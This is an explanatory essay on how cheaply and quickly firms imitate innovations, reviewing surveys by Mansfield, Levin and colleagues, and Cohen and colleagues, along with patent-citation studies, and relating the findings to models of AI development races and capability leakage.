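# How much it costs and how long it takes to imitate an innovation, and what this implies for models of AI races

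## What do imitation cost, imitation lag and leakage mean?

When a company introduces a new product or process, rivals often follow with their own version. Economists call this imitation, and they long argued about its effects without knowing how much it cost the imitator or how long it took. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, wrote that nobody had tried to measure imitation costs before he surveyed firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries.

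The same questions now come up about artificial intelligence. The leader is the developer that first reaches a given level of capability, and a follower is a rival that reaches it later. To judge whether competition makes AI development more dangerous, or whether one company or country could keep its lead for good, we need to know roughly how cheaply and quickly followers catch up.

### Why race models need a number for the follower

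*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* defines a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the company that develops the technology first. A race model describes such a competition mathematically. The modeller decides who takes part, what each player can choose (such as how fast to work or how many precautions to take) and what each gets for winning or losing, then works out what self-interested players would do. Economists wrote the early models around 1980 to study spending on research and development, and the AI versions add the chance of a disaster.

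*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If each team also considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.3 in capability over the second team produces a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 produces a 40 per cent chance.

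In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the size of the lead determines the outcome. But they drew the developers' capabilities at random and held them fixed, so no developer copies another. Anyone applying the model to real developers has to get the size of the lead from another source.

Later models let the gap change over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Under some conditions, the leader does best to pause until its rival catches up, after which both hold back. Whether pausing benefits the leader depends on how the rival behaves during and after the pause. The follower in this model closes the gap only by its own work. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation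 RAND, simulates competition between two economies under thousands of different assumptions. The early lead faded when forces such as the spread of technology were strong enough, but even a modest lead grew into dominance when the leader's gains fed further gains fast enough.

Easy copying affects these predictions in different directions. It narrows the lead, and in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a narrower lead makes the leader careless. It also reduces the reward for finishing first, and Mansfield noted economists' old worry that cheap imitation leaves firms with little reason to innovate. The follower's conduct matters too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

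### Six measures and one invented project

In a hypothetical case, a leader works on a product for 24 months, spends 100 million and launches it. A follower starts 6 months after the launch, works for 12 months and spends 60 million.

The imitation cost ratio, c, is the follower's cost of producing a matching innovation divided by the originator's cost. Here it is 0.60. The ratio depends heavily on which costs are counted. Mansfield included applied research, product specification, the prototype or pilot plant, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing, plus the cost of inventing around a patent if there was one. By this broad measure, copying cost about two-thirds as much as the original on average. Counting only research spending could give quite a different ratio for the same product.

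The imitation time ratio is the length of the imitator's project divided by the length of the innovator's, here 12 over 24, or 0.50. Mansfield measured the imitator's project from the start of its applied research to the date its product went on sale, so the ratio excludes any months the imitator spent idle or unaware of the innovation before its research began.

Those months do count towards the imitation lag, L, which is the calendar time between when the leader reaches a level and when the follower does. Here the follower waited 6 months and then worked for 12, so the lag is 18 months even though the work took the follower half as long as it took the leader.

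Two more invented rivals of the same leader show how far these numbers can come apart.

| Rival | Starts work | Works for | Spends | Cost ratio (c) | Time ratio | Lag (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late starter (the case above) | 6 months after launch | 12 months | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 18 months |
| Early starter | 6 months before launch | 12 months | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| Parallel developer | 22 months before launch | 24 months | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 months |

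The early starter heard the rumours sooner than the late one but is no better at copying. The parallel developer copied nothing, yet it has the shortest lag in the table.

Race models also need measures of what passes from leader to follower, which a single project can't provide without further assumptions. The spillover share, β, is the fraction of the leader's research effort that counts as if the rival had done it. If the late starter needed 100 units of effort to match the product, did 60 itself and got the other 40 from the leader's work, β is 0.40.

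The imitation hazard, λ, is the probability per year that a follower obtains the leader's latest advance by copying. It assumes that a follower has either copied the advance or not, with no partial copying. If followers waited 18 months on average for each advance, always obtained it by copying, and had the same chance of doing so every month until they succeeded, the hazard would be about 49 per cent a year.

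The catch-up rate, φ, describes gradual leakage better. It is the fraction of the capability gap that leakage closes per year. If φ is 0.5 and a follower starts 20 points behind on some scale of capability, and the leader does not improve, leakage alone closes 10 points of the gap in the first year and 5 in the second. The follower learns less each year because there is less left to learn from the leader.

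*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes a gap in points from a lag in months. If the leader speeds up, the gap grows even if the lag stays at six months. One possible scale for measuring the gap in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score.

The length of an imitation lag depends on whether it is counted from when the original model was finished or from when it was announced, which is usually some time later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) passes on a word-of-mouth report about o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to the report, OpenAI's rival Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished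 o1 some time earlier, so the lag counted from that date is unknown.

### Ideas, outputs and weights

Leakage is any flow of a leader's knowledge, outputs or files that helps a rival and earns the leader nothing for that help. How much the follower saves depends heavily on what leaks, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how developers make a model.

Current AI models consist largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. According to Epoch AI, experiments use most of the compute that AI developers pay for.

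Leaks of ideas are the hardest to stop. Some ideas are methods, such as a better way to arrange the computation, and they spread through published papers, gossip and people who change jobs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models, so efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies. An idea can also be just the knowledge that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others pour effort into doing it too. This knowledge saves them the expense of exploring dead ends and the effort of persuading themselves to try, but they still have to do the training. In Epoch AI's illustration, even a follower that understood a new method on the day of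 its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would use those months to make further progress.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A rival can do this by collecting the text, code or other material that a model produces for its users. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. A customer who sees only the finished text can train only on that text, but most people now call this distillation too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation can spread capabilities even from closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's own service. It also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires an existing teacher.

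The weights are the artefact itself, so whoever holds the file can run the model and train it further without paying for the original training run. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file. This counts as leakage even though nothing is stolen, because rivals benefit without paying the developer. A closed model's weights get out only through theft or a lapse in security. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across its role-played AI races, though this shows what the players thought plausible, not how often such theft happens. A thief who gets the weights does not learn from them how to make the next model, and a year later may be as far behind as before.

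A single leakage number therefore can't measure all three. Stolen weights arrive all at once, so the imitation hazard is the natural measure for them, while ideas mostly leak gradually, which fits a spillover share or a catch-up rate. Epoch AI points out that the developers with the most compute also learn from those with less, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. A flow of ideas that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow the gap between them.

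### A short lag and a cheap copy

A short lag does not prove heavy leakage, though it is often read that way. Two companies with similar staff, similar chips and the same published research may arrive at nearly the same time without any help from each other, as in the case of the parallel developer in the table.

Gan infers the amount of leakage by comparing the lag with the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. A follower that has stayed six months behind by doing all its own research would continue at the same speed and draw level in six months. If it had relied largely on leakage, it would take longer, because it would gain less from leakage as it got closer. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply that 80 per cent of the follower's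 progress came from the leader. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag implies 94 per cent and an eight-month lag 58 per cent.

The lag alone is therefore compatible with almost any amount of leakage. Outsiders can observe a lag, but they can observe a catch-up time only if the leader stops advancing. Gan took both times from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. In his fuller version, leakage closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, or a little over 70 per cent in a year if the leader has stopped. The monthly rate follows from the scenario, and nobody has measured it.

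In AI, a follower that arrives later pays less even if it learns nothing from the leader, because costs fall for everybody. Chips improve, and so do methods. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. It is therefore also a mistake to take a cheap copy as proof that imitation is cheap.

In the earlier example, the late starter spent 60 where the leader had spent 100. If the leader could by then have repeated the whole project for 75, anyone who waited would have saved 25 of the 40. The remaining 15 is the imitation discount, the part of a follower's saving that is left once the general fall in costs is removed. The spillover share, β, is also smaller. At the new prices, 60 buys what cost the leader 80, so leakage accounts for only the other 20, and β is 0.20 rather than the 0.40 suggested by the raw figures. This correction is still imperfect,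 because some of the general fall in costs may come from methods the leader published.

The cost ratio will also be too low if it compares the follower's final training run with the leader's whole budget. Suppose the leader's 100 consisted of 80 for experiments and 20 for the final run, and the follower's 60 consisted of 50 and 10. That comparison gives a ratio of 0.10, when the true ratio is 0.60. This mistake is a real risk when comparing AI developers, because followers also experiment a great deal. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs.

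## What did it cost firms to copy each other's innovations, and how long did it take?

The most direct measurements of copying come from studies in which economists questioned American manufacturers, starting around 1980. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the first study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. The average of about two-thirds mentioned earlier comes from that study. A much larger survey, led from Yale University, followed in 1983 and defined the cost of copying differently. Other studies examined how soon rivals found out about an innovation and how firms tried to stop them.

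### Forty-eight new products

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 recent products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Mansfield and his colleagues chose both the firms and the products more or less at random. The innovating firms supplied the cost of each product and the time it took to reach the market. The study covered only legal imitation. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so the researchers could draw on actual experience for those. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much a copy would cost and how long it would take.

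On average, the imitator spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long, but products varied widely. The cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of them, so a model that only tried values of c between 0.40 and 0.90 would miss about half the sample. The time ratio varied even more. It was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half the products, so some imitators took longer than the innovator. Products that were cheap to copy also tended to be quick to copy.

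For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. According to Mansfield, the innovator in many of these cases had a technical edge from long experience with related products. Patents do not disclose such know-how, and rivals cannot easily get it in other ways, at least for a while.

The choice of products affects the averages too. Mansfield and his colleagues found that rivals were more likely to enter within four years when the cost ratio was low, so a study limited to copied products would make copying look cheaper than it is. Including the 14 uncopied products helps to correct this, but the innovator had to guess what copying them would have cost a rival.

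Mansfield's list of costs also doesn't mention projects that the innovator abandoned along the way, an omission that probably works in the opposite direction. A follower that knows what worked can skip some of those dead ends, so the ratio would probably be lower if the innovator's figure included them.

In the 1981 study, rivals copied about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years of their introduction, so the median imitation lag for these products was under four years. These figures exclude commercial failures and products that had been on the market for less than four years. The firms thought that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

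### What research managers estimated

For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed senior research managers and received 650 replies, a response rate of 41.6 per cent. The replies covered 130 narrow industrial categories, or "lines of business", such as petroleum refining and medical instruments. Managers described what was typical of their industry rather than their own firm, which made them more willing to answer because they did not have to reveal company secrets.

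The managers estimated how much a firm would have to spend to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. They chose from a set of ranges, expressed as percentages of the innovator's research and development (R&D) cost. The table below sorts 127 industries by their median answer for new products. The last column gives a rough average, calculated with each industry at the midpoint of its range. For the two open-ended categories, it uses 112.5 and 137.5 per cent, the values Levin and colleagues used to calculate averages for comparison with the 1981 study.

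| New product | Under 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100% | No timely copy possible | Rough average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 1 | 4 | 17 | 63 | 30 | 12 | 93% |
| Major, unpatented | 5 | 13 | 58 | 40 | 7 | 4 | 71% |
| Typical, patented | 2 | 18 | 64 | 32 | 9 | 2 | 69% |
| Typical, unpatented | 9 | 58 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 52% |

Respondents in 109 of the 127 industries estimated that copying a major unpatented product would cost more than half of what the innovator spent on R&D. That count includes four industries where respondents thought nobody could copy it in time. For a typical unpatented product, respondents in 67 industries estimated the cost at half or less. The answers for new production processes were very similar.

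A major innovation therefore cost about 20 percentage points more to copy than a typical one. Race models are mostly about major advances, so an average over ordinary products would probably understate the follower's costs. A patent added roughly another 20 points across all industries, though far more in drugs than in electronics. In a few industries, managers thought that patents made copying cheaper or faster, and managers in a disproportionate number of these industries also complained that patent documents disclosed too much. Some products, including guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, were expensive to copy with or without a patent. Levin and colleagues suggest that these products are too complex to take apart and reproduce cheaply.

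The managers also estimated how long duplication would take. Here there are answers for 129 industries.

| New product | Under 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years | No timely copy possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 3 | 22 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 5 | 39 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 18 | 67 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

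In 89 of the 129 industries, respondents expected a major unpatented product to take one to three years to copy. In 85, they expected a typical unpatented product to take less than a year. These answers cannot give an imitation time ratio because they don't include how long the innovator's own project took. They are closer to an imitation lag, but only for a follower that starts work when the product appears.

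Earlier research had shown that in some industries a firm could finish sooner by spending more, so Levin and colleagues asked for the cost and time of achieving the same result. A model that takes the cost from the first table but assumes that the follower rushes may therefore understate the cost of imitation.

### Research alone, or the whole launch

The Yale survey's rough average of 71 per cent for major unpatented products is close to Mansfield's 65 per cent, but the two figures cover different costs. The survey counted only R&D, while Mansfield counted everything a firm spends up to the launch, including the factory and the marketing. An imitator can learn a lot from the innovator's research and still have to equip a factory and find customers.

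*Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) breaks down the cost of products introduced in 1985. In American firms, applied research, specifications and prototypes made up 43 per cent of the total. Tooling and plant, production start-up, and marketing before the launch made up the other 57 per cent.

Suppose an innovator spends 100, divided in this way, with 43 going to research and 57 to launch, and an imitator must also spend 57 on launch. If the imitator spends 65 in total, as in the 1981 study, only 8 is left for research, about 0.19 of what the innovator spent on it. Under the same assumption, the Yale averages for unpatented products, 0.52 and 0.71 of the innovator's research cost, become 0.79 and 0.88 of its total cost.

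So the two studies agree less than they appear to. Perhaps the imitators in the 1981 study also saved on plant and marketing, or perhaps the managers in the Yale survey overestimated how much research a copy needs. The samples also differ, since the 1981 study covered four industries and the Yale survey more than a hundred. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right. For a race won by whoever develops a technology first, the cost of R&D is the more relevant measure, and it would be a mistake to use two-thirds for it just because that figure is the best known.

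### Why Japanese firms copied more cheaply

Mansfield's article on Japan also has evidence on whether firms save time and money on launching a product when they use technology from outside the firm. He paired 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of the same industry and similar size. Every firm reported the average time and money it had spent on new products between 1975 and 1985, separately for products based on its own technology and products based on outside technology.

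Japanese firms spent about 25 per cent less time and about 50 per cent less money on products based on outside technology than on products based on their own. American firms spent almost as much time and money on one kind as on the other. They saved time and money while developing products from outside technology, but bringing those products to market took longer than it did with their own technology and cost about as much. For Japanese firms, bringing a product to market cost less than half as much when the technology came from outside.

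Mansfield attributes part of the difference to what the firms did with the borrowed technology. Japanese firms were more likely to make significant technical changes to the product and to cut its production cost substantially, whereas American firms spent heavily on marketing it. The assumption that an imitator pays its full launch costs therefore seems about right for the American firms in this sample but wrong for the Japanese firms.

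The Japanese saving of 50 per cent compares products made by the same firms, so it is not a value of c. Outside technology also includes more than rivals' products, although Mansfield says that many of the resulting products imitated others in important respects. The comparison does show that the saving depends on the follower as well as on the innovation, a dependence that a race model leaves out if it gives every rival the same c.

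Starting later can help firms adopt a technology faster. Mansfield found that industrial robots took about 12 years to reach half of the major potential users in an American industry, and about 8 years in a Japanese one. Japan's later start accounted for the whole difference, because its firms could draw on earlier experience in the United States and elsewhere. These figures measure how quickly firms began using robots, not how long they took to copy a rival's design.

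### How well do managers know their rivals?

All the Yale figures are managers' judgements about what happens in their industry, and so are the estimates for the 14 uncopied products in the 1981 study. Mansfield's work on Japan incidentally tested such judgements, because he asked both 50 Japanese and 75 American firms to compare the cost and speed of innovation in the two countries. The Japanese firms' answers implied that Americans spent 23 per cent more, and the American firms' answers implied 10 per cent more. In electrical equipment, the Americans thought they took 3 per cent longer than the Japanese, but the Japanese thought the Americans took 42 per cent longer.

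Mansfield says the firms had reasonably precise records of their own projects but sometimes had to rely on their executives' best judgement about rivals. An error of that size in the Yale survey could move an industry into a different range in the tables.

Managers in the Yale survey also disagreed with others in their own industry, and they disagreed so much about cost that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of copying in manufacturing as a whole, but a poor guide to how that cost differs between industries. Its estimates of time are better for comparing industries, because the differences were significant for every kind of innovation except typical patented processes.

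Some of the disagreement may come from the survey questions. The economist Richard Gilbert, who commented on the paper when it appeared, suggested that the questionnaire should define R&D because firms use the term differently. The categories may also have been too broad. A manager in the compressor industry asked whether the questions were about large, medium or small compressors, because he considered the technologies fundamentally different. Levin and colleagues told him to note on the form wherever his answers depended on size, and he returned it without any notes.

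For 55 of the 130 lines of business, only one or two managers replied. Most of the main findings still held when Levin and colleagues used only the other 75, but they had no similar check for firms missing from the survey. The survey covered only companies with publicly traded shares, which excluded most start-ups, and Gilbert pointed out that it could not include competitors that had already failed. If some of those had failed while trying to copy a rival, the survey would make copying look easier than it was.

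Gilbert also thought that agreement with earlier studies was a reason to believe the Yale results. But the studies were not fully independent, which weakens that reason. Levin and colleagues based their questions about copying on those of Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, so any bias from the way the questions were asked could affect both sets of results.

### How rivals found out

In a 1985 study, Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly information reached their rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

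Rivals can therefore learn of a decision while the project is still under way. If the leader works on a product for 24 months, as in the invented example, rivals would typically hear of the decision 6 to 12 months before the launch. That is early enough for the example's "early starter" to begin work 6 months before the launch.

Rivals learned how a product worked within about a year, but the Yale managers expected a major product to take one to three years to duplicate. Their ratings of seven ways to learn about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), help to explain the difference.

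| Way of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent R&D | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Taking the product apart (reverse engineering) | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Hiring the innovator's R&D staff | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patent documents | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

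The managers rated doing their own research highest among the ways to learn about another firm's technology. One of the managers who tested the questionnaire said that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's other research. Similarly, Mansfield reports that firms and countries that spend more on R&D tend to adopt technology developed by others more quickly. An imitator therefore needs researchers who can use the knowledge it gets from others.

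Licensing ranks third for products and second for processes, but it does not count as leakage, because the innovator gets paid. Reverse engineering does count, and it works much better for products than for processes, because anyone can buy a product and take it apart, while a process stays inside the factory.

These ratings are much less precise than the estimates of cost and time. Zvi Griliches, another economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that one person's five might be another person's four or six. Ratings also differed widely between industries. For hiring the innovator's staff to learn about products, the average rating was 2.8 or less in a fifth of the industries and 5.0 or more in another fifth. In about a third of the industries, hiring was the highest-rated way to learn about a competitor's processes, at 5.1 on average, although Levin and colleagues were not entirely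 satisfied with the statistical method that produced this grouping.

The managers also thought that only a few firms could copy an important innovation. For a major new product, they put the number at three to five in 73 of the 129 industries, and at two or fewer in another 27. For a typical product, the most common answer was six to ten. This fits race models with a handful of competitors better than the idea that anyone can copy an innovation once the knowledge is out. The estimates of cost and time therefore apply to capable rivals. Other firms might have to spend far more to duplicate a major innovation, or might not manage it at all.

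### Head starts and secrecy

Mansfield found that firms routinely introduced new products that rivals could copy for less than the innovator had spent, although people have long worried that cheap imitation discourages innovation. Sometimes a well-known brand or another advantage discouraged imitators. More often, at least in his sample, firms expected to make a profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

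The Yale survey found something similar. Managers rated ways to protect the advantage from a new product on the same kind of seven-point scale. Sales and service efforts scored highest at 5.59, followed by lead time (the advantage of being first) at 5.41. Patents scored 4.33 and secrecy 3.57. An industry's rating for lead time was almost unrelated to the cost or time of duplication there. Even where they were related, the correlation was below 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match.

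Levin and colleagues conclude that a head start can be profitable even when copying is quick and cheap. A race model should therefore not assume that a short imitation lag means a small prize for finishing first, and the modeller needs separate evidence for each.

Firms may also have become more secretive after the Yale survey. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. The laboratories estimated the percentage of their innovations that each method had effectively protected, rather than rating the methods on a seven-point scale as in the Yale survey. For new products, lead time averaged 53 per cent, secrecy 51 per cent and patents 35 per cent. For new processes, secrecy averaged 51 per cent, lead time 38 per cent and patents 23 per cent.

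To compare these results with the Yale survey, Cohen and colleagues took 33 industries that appeared in both and left out the smaller firms. The number of these industries in which secrecy was among the top two methods of protecting new products rose from zero in 1983 to 24 in 1994. For processes, it rose from 12 to 31.

Because the two surveys used different scales, Cohen and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores and looked for other evidence that the change was real. A 1995 pilot survey by the National Science Foundation used a scale more like Yale's, and its respondents also rated secrecy well above patents for new products. Japanese firms that were asked the Carnegie Mellon questions rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods, so the wording does not seem to favour secrecy automatically.

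The estimates of how fast information leaked date from the early and mid-1980s, before this second survey. If firms later got better at keeping secrets, those estimates may overstate how fast information leaked in the 1990s. But we can't tell from a manager's opinion that secrecy works how long it delayed a rival, or how much more the rival had to spend.

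## What do patent citations show about how knowledge spreads?

Patent citations are a written record, so unlike surveys, they don't depend on what managers remember and are willing to tell. Every US patent lists earlier patents relevant to the new invention. If an IBM patent cites an Intel patent, economists often take this as a sign that IBM's inventors learned something from Intel.

A patent's list of citations has a legal purpose, which is to mark out what was already known and so limit what the patent can cover. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023) note in *Strategic Citation* that the United States is unique in requiring applicants to cite any document they know to be relevant. Caballero and Jaffe (1993) explain in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders* that applicants have mixed motives, because a long list can narrow the patent, but leaving out an important reference can give a court grounds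 to cancel it. The patent examiner, who decides whether to grant the patent, also makes the final decision on what the list includes, so it may contain patents that the inventor had never heard of.

### Do inventors learn more from their neighbours?

If knowledge spreads through conversation and job changes, inventors should cite nearby patents more than distant ones. But a Silicon Valley patent on computer chips would get many local citations anyway, because so many chip makers are there. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) introduced a way to separate the local spread of knowledge from the concentration of industries.

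"Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations" starts with a set of "originating" patents and the later patents that cited them, excluding cases in which an organisation cited itself. It pairs each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the originating patent. It then compares how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the originating patent. Suppose 80 of 1,000 citing patents come from the same metropolitan area as the originating patents, but only 40 of the 1,000 controls do. The industry's location explains 40 of the 80 matches, and the other 40 are the evidence of local knowledge flow.

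Jaffe and colleagues found that citing patents were more likely than control patents to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited patents. The effect was particularly significant for metropolitan areas and faded over time.

Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean challenged this result in 2005. According to AcaWiki's *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, a summary of their article, they objected that the technology classes were too broad, so many controls came from different industries than the patents they were matched to. In the example above, the originating patents might cover a kind of laser made mostly in one city, while the controls cover optics in general. If controls from the laser industry also matched 80 times in 1,000, there would be no local effect. When Thompson and Fox-Kean used narrower classes on a subset of the data, the effects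 for states and metropolitan areas disappeared, but the effect for countries remained.

Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) praised the challenge's careful data collection in a published comment on it, *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*. But choosing controls from narrower patent classes does not always improve the comparison. Some patents have no close match and drop out, which may leave an unusual sample. And if a city's firms specialise in lasers because they learn from one another, a control from the same narrow field removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

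### How many citations reflect learning?

Patent examiners also add citations, which raises a more basic doubt about whether citations show what inventors knew. Since 2001, US patents have shown which citations the examiner added. *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2006) found that examiners had added about two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40 per cent of patents.

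In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2006), Thompson compared the citations that inventors and examiners had added to the same patent. Because both kinds concern the same invention, he didn't need a control patent from the right class. At the average citation lag, inventors' citations were 20 per cent more likely than examiners' to match the country of the citing patent. For US inventors, they were 25 per cent more likely to match its state or metropolitan area. Thompson, one of the critics, had therefore found a local effect by a different method. Within the United States the effect declined with time, but national borders remained a barrier.

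The applicant's lawyers also search for earlier patents, so some of the citations that examiners did not add come from the lawyers rather than the inventor. Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, studied citations that were unlikely to involve any flow of knowledge from the cited invention to the citing one. Their results challenged the idea that citations cluster locally because knowledge spreads locally. They accept that local knowledge flows may well exist, but doubt that patent citations capture them.

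In a survey published in 2000, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty asked inventors about the patents they had cited. They estimated that about a quarter of citations reflected a fairly clear flow of knowledge, about half reflected none, and the rest were uncertain. They still considered citations a usable but noisy measure of knowledge flow, because inventors reported more contact with the patents they had cited than with similar patents they had not.

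Averaging over thousands of citations removes random noise, so a large sample can still show that knowledge flows more readily to one group than to another, though not how much knowledge flowed. For a model of a race between countries, the most useful finding is that the border effect held up under both the narrower controls and the comparison with examiners. Its size may have changed since. In *Is Distance Dying at Last?*, Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen examined over two million citations from 1975 to 1999 and found that the tendency to cite domestic patents sooner than foreign ones had weakened.

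### One rate for diffusion, another for obsolescence

The age of cited patents gives some indication of how quickly knowledge spreads. Caballero and Jaffe took a random 1 per cent sample of the patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992, a total of 12,592 patents with 81,777 citations. The average gap between a patent and the ones it cited was about 16 years, the median was about 10, and the most common was about 3.

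It would be wrong to conclude that knowledge takes 16 years to spread. An inventor cites an old patent if two things are true: the inventor (or someone else involved in the application) knows about it, and it is still relevant. The first becomes more likely as the patent ages, and the second less likely. The citation function multiplies them. In its simplest form, the rate at which new patents cite a patent that is k years old is

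A × e^(−ok) × (1 − e^(−dk))

where d is the diffusion rate, o is the obsolescence rate and A is a constant that scales the whole curve. The term in brackets is the probability that an inventor has come across the idea, and the middle term is the share of its usefulness that remains. When Caballero and Jaffe fitted this form to their data, d came out at 0.816 a year and o at 0.074. The table works out what these rates imply.

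| Years since the cited patent | Probability that an inventor knows of it | Usefulness remaining | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 93% | 52% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 91% | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 98% | 69% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | over 99% | 23% | 23% |

Citations to an idea peak after about three years, although more than half of inventors know of it after one. Inventors take an average of 1/d years, or about 1.2 years, to learn of an idea. With the same rates of diffusion and obsolescence, the average citation lag is almost 15 years, because old ideas stay useful for so long. If ideas went out of date twice as fast, the average lag would fall to about 8 years, even if inventors learned of them no faster.

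Caballero and Jaffe preferred a version of their model in which ideas become obsolete as new ones accumulate, rather than simply as time passes. It fitted the data much better, with squared errors about 30 per cent lower. Across their versions, the diffusion rate stayed between 0.7 and about 0.8, which implies an average diffusion lag of one to two years. They note that this is consistent with Mansfield's survey, in which rivals learned of development decisions within 12 to 18 months.

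The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate of d depends mostly on citations made in the first few years, and these may not all reflect what inventors knew. Caballero and Jaffe counted the years from the grant of the cited patent to the grant of the citing one. At the time, patents took about two years on average to go from application to grant, and the US patent office kept applications secret until they were granted. An inventor whose patent was granted a year after the one it cites had therefore usually applied before the cited patent was public. Either the knowledge had leaked in some other way, or an examiner or lawyer added the citation later. To the extent that examiners and lawyers added these citations, inventors learned more slowly than the estimate suggests.

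In the version with two clocks, diffusion takes the same amount of time however fast new ideas arrive. If the leader in a race doubles its pace, more of its advances are too recent for a follower to have heard of, so the follower can build on a smaller share of the leader's knowledge. Caballero and Jaffe assumed that diffusion time is fixed and did not test whether it changes, so anyone who uses the assumption in a race model should also try a diffusion rate that rises with the pace of research.

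Caballero and Jaffe also estimated how much each generation of ideas helped later inventors. After allowing for obsolescence, the average idea from the start of the twentieth century generated about five times as much spillover as a recent one. These estimates are relative, so they don't give a value for the spillover share, β. They also depend on a judgement about why citations per patent rose from about 5 in 1975 to about 7.6 in 1992. Caballero and Jaffe attributed the rise to changes in citation practice, such as computerised searching, rather than to inventors using more of one another's work.

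### How long firms take to cite one another

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) applies a similar function to scientific papers as well as patents. It covers the 200 American firms with the largest research programmes and 110 leading universities, using papers from 1981 to 1999 and the firms' 356,000 patents from 1975 to 1999. Its main measure is the modal lag, the age at which a paper or patent is most likely to be cited.

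| Who cites whom | Scientific papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| A firm cites another firm | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |
| A firm cites itself | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| A firm cites a university | 3.0 years | – |
| A university cites another university | 3.1 years | – |

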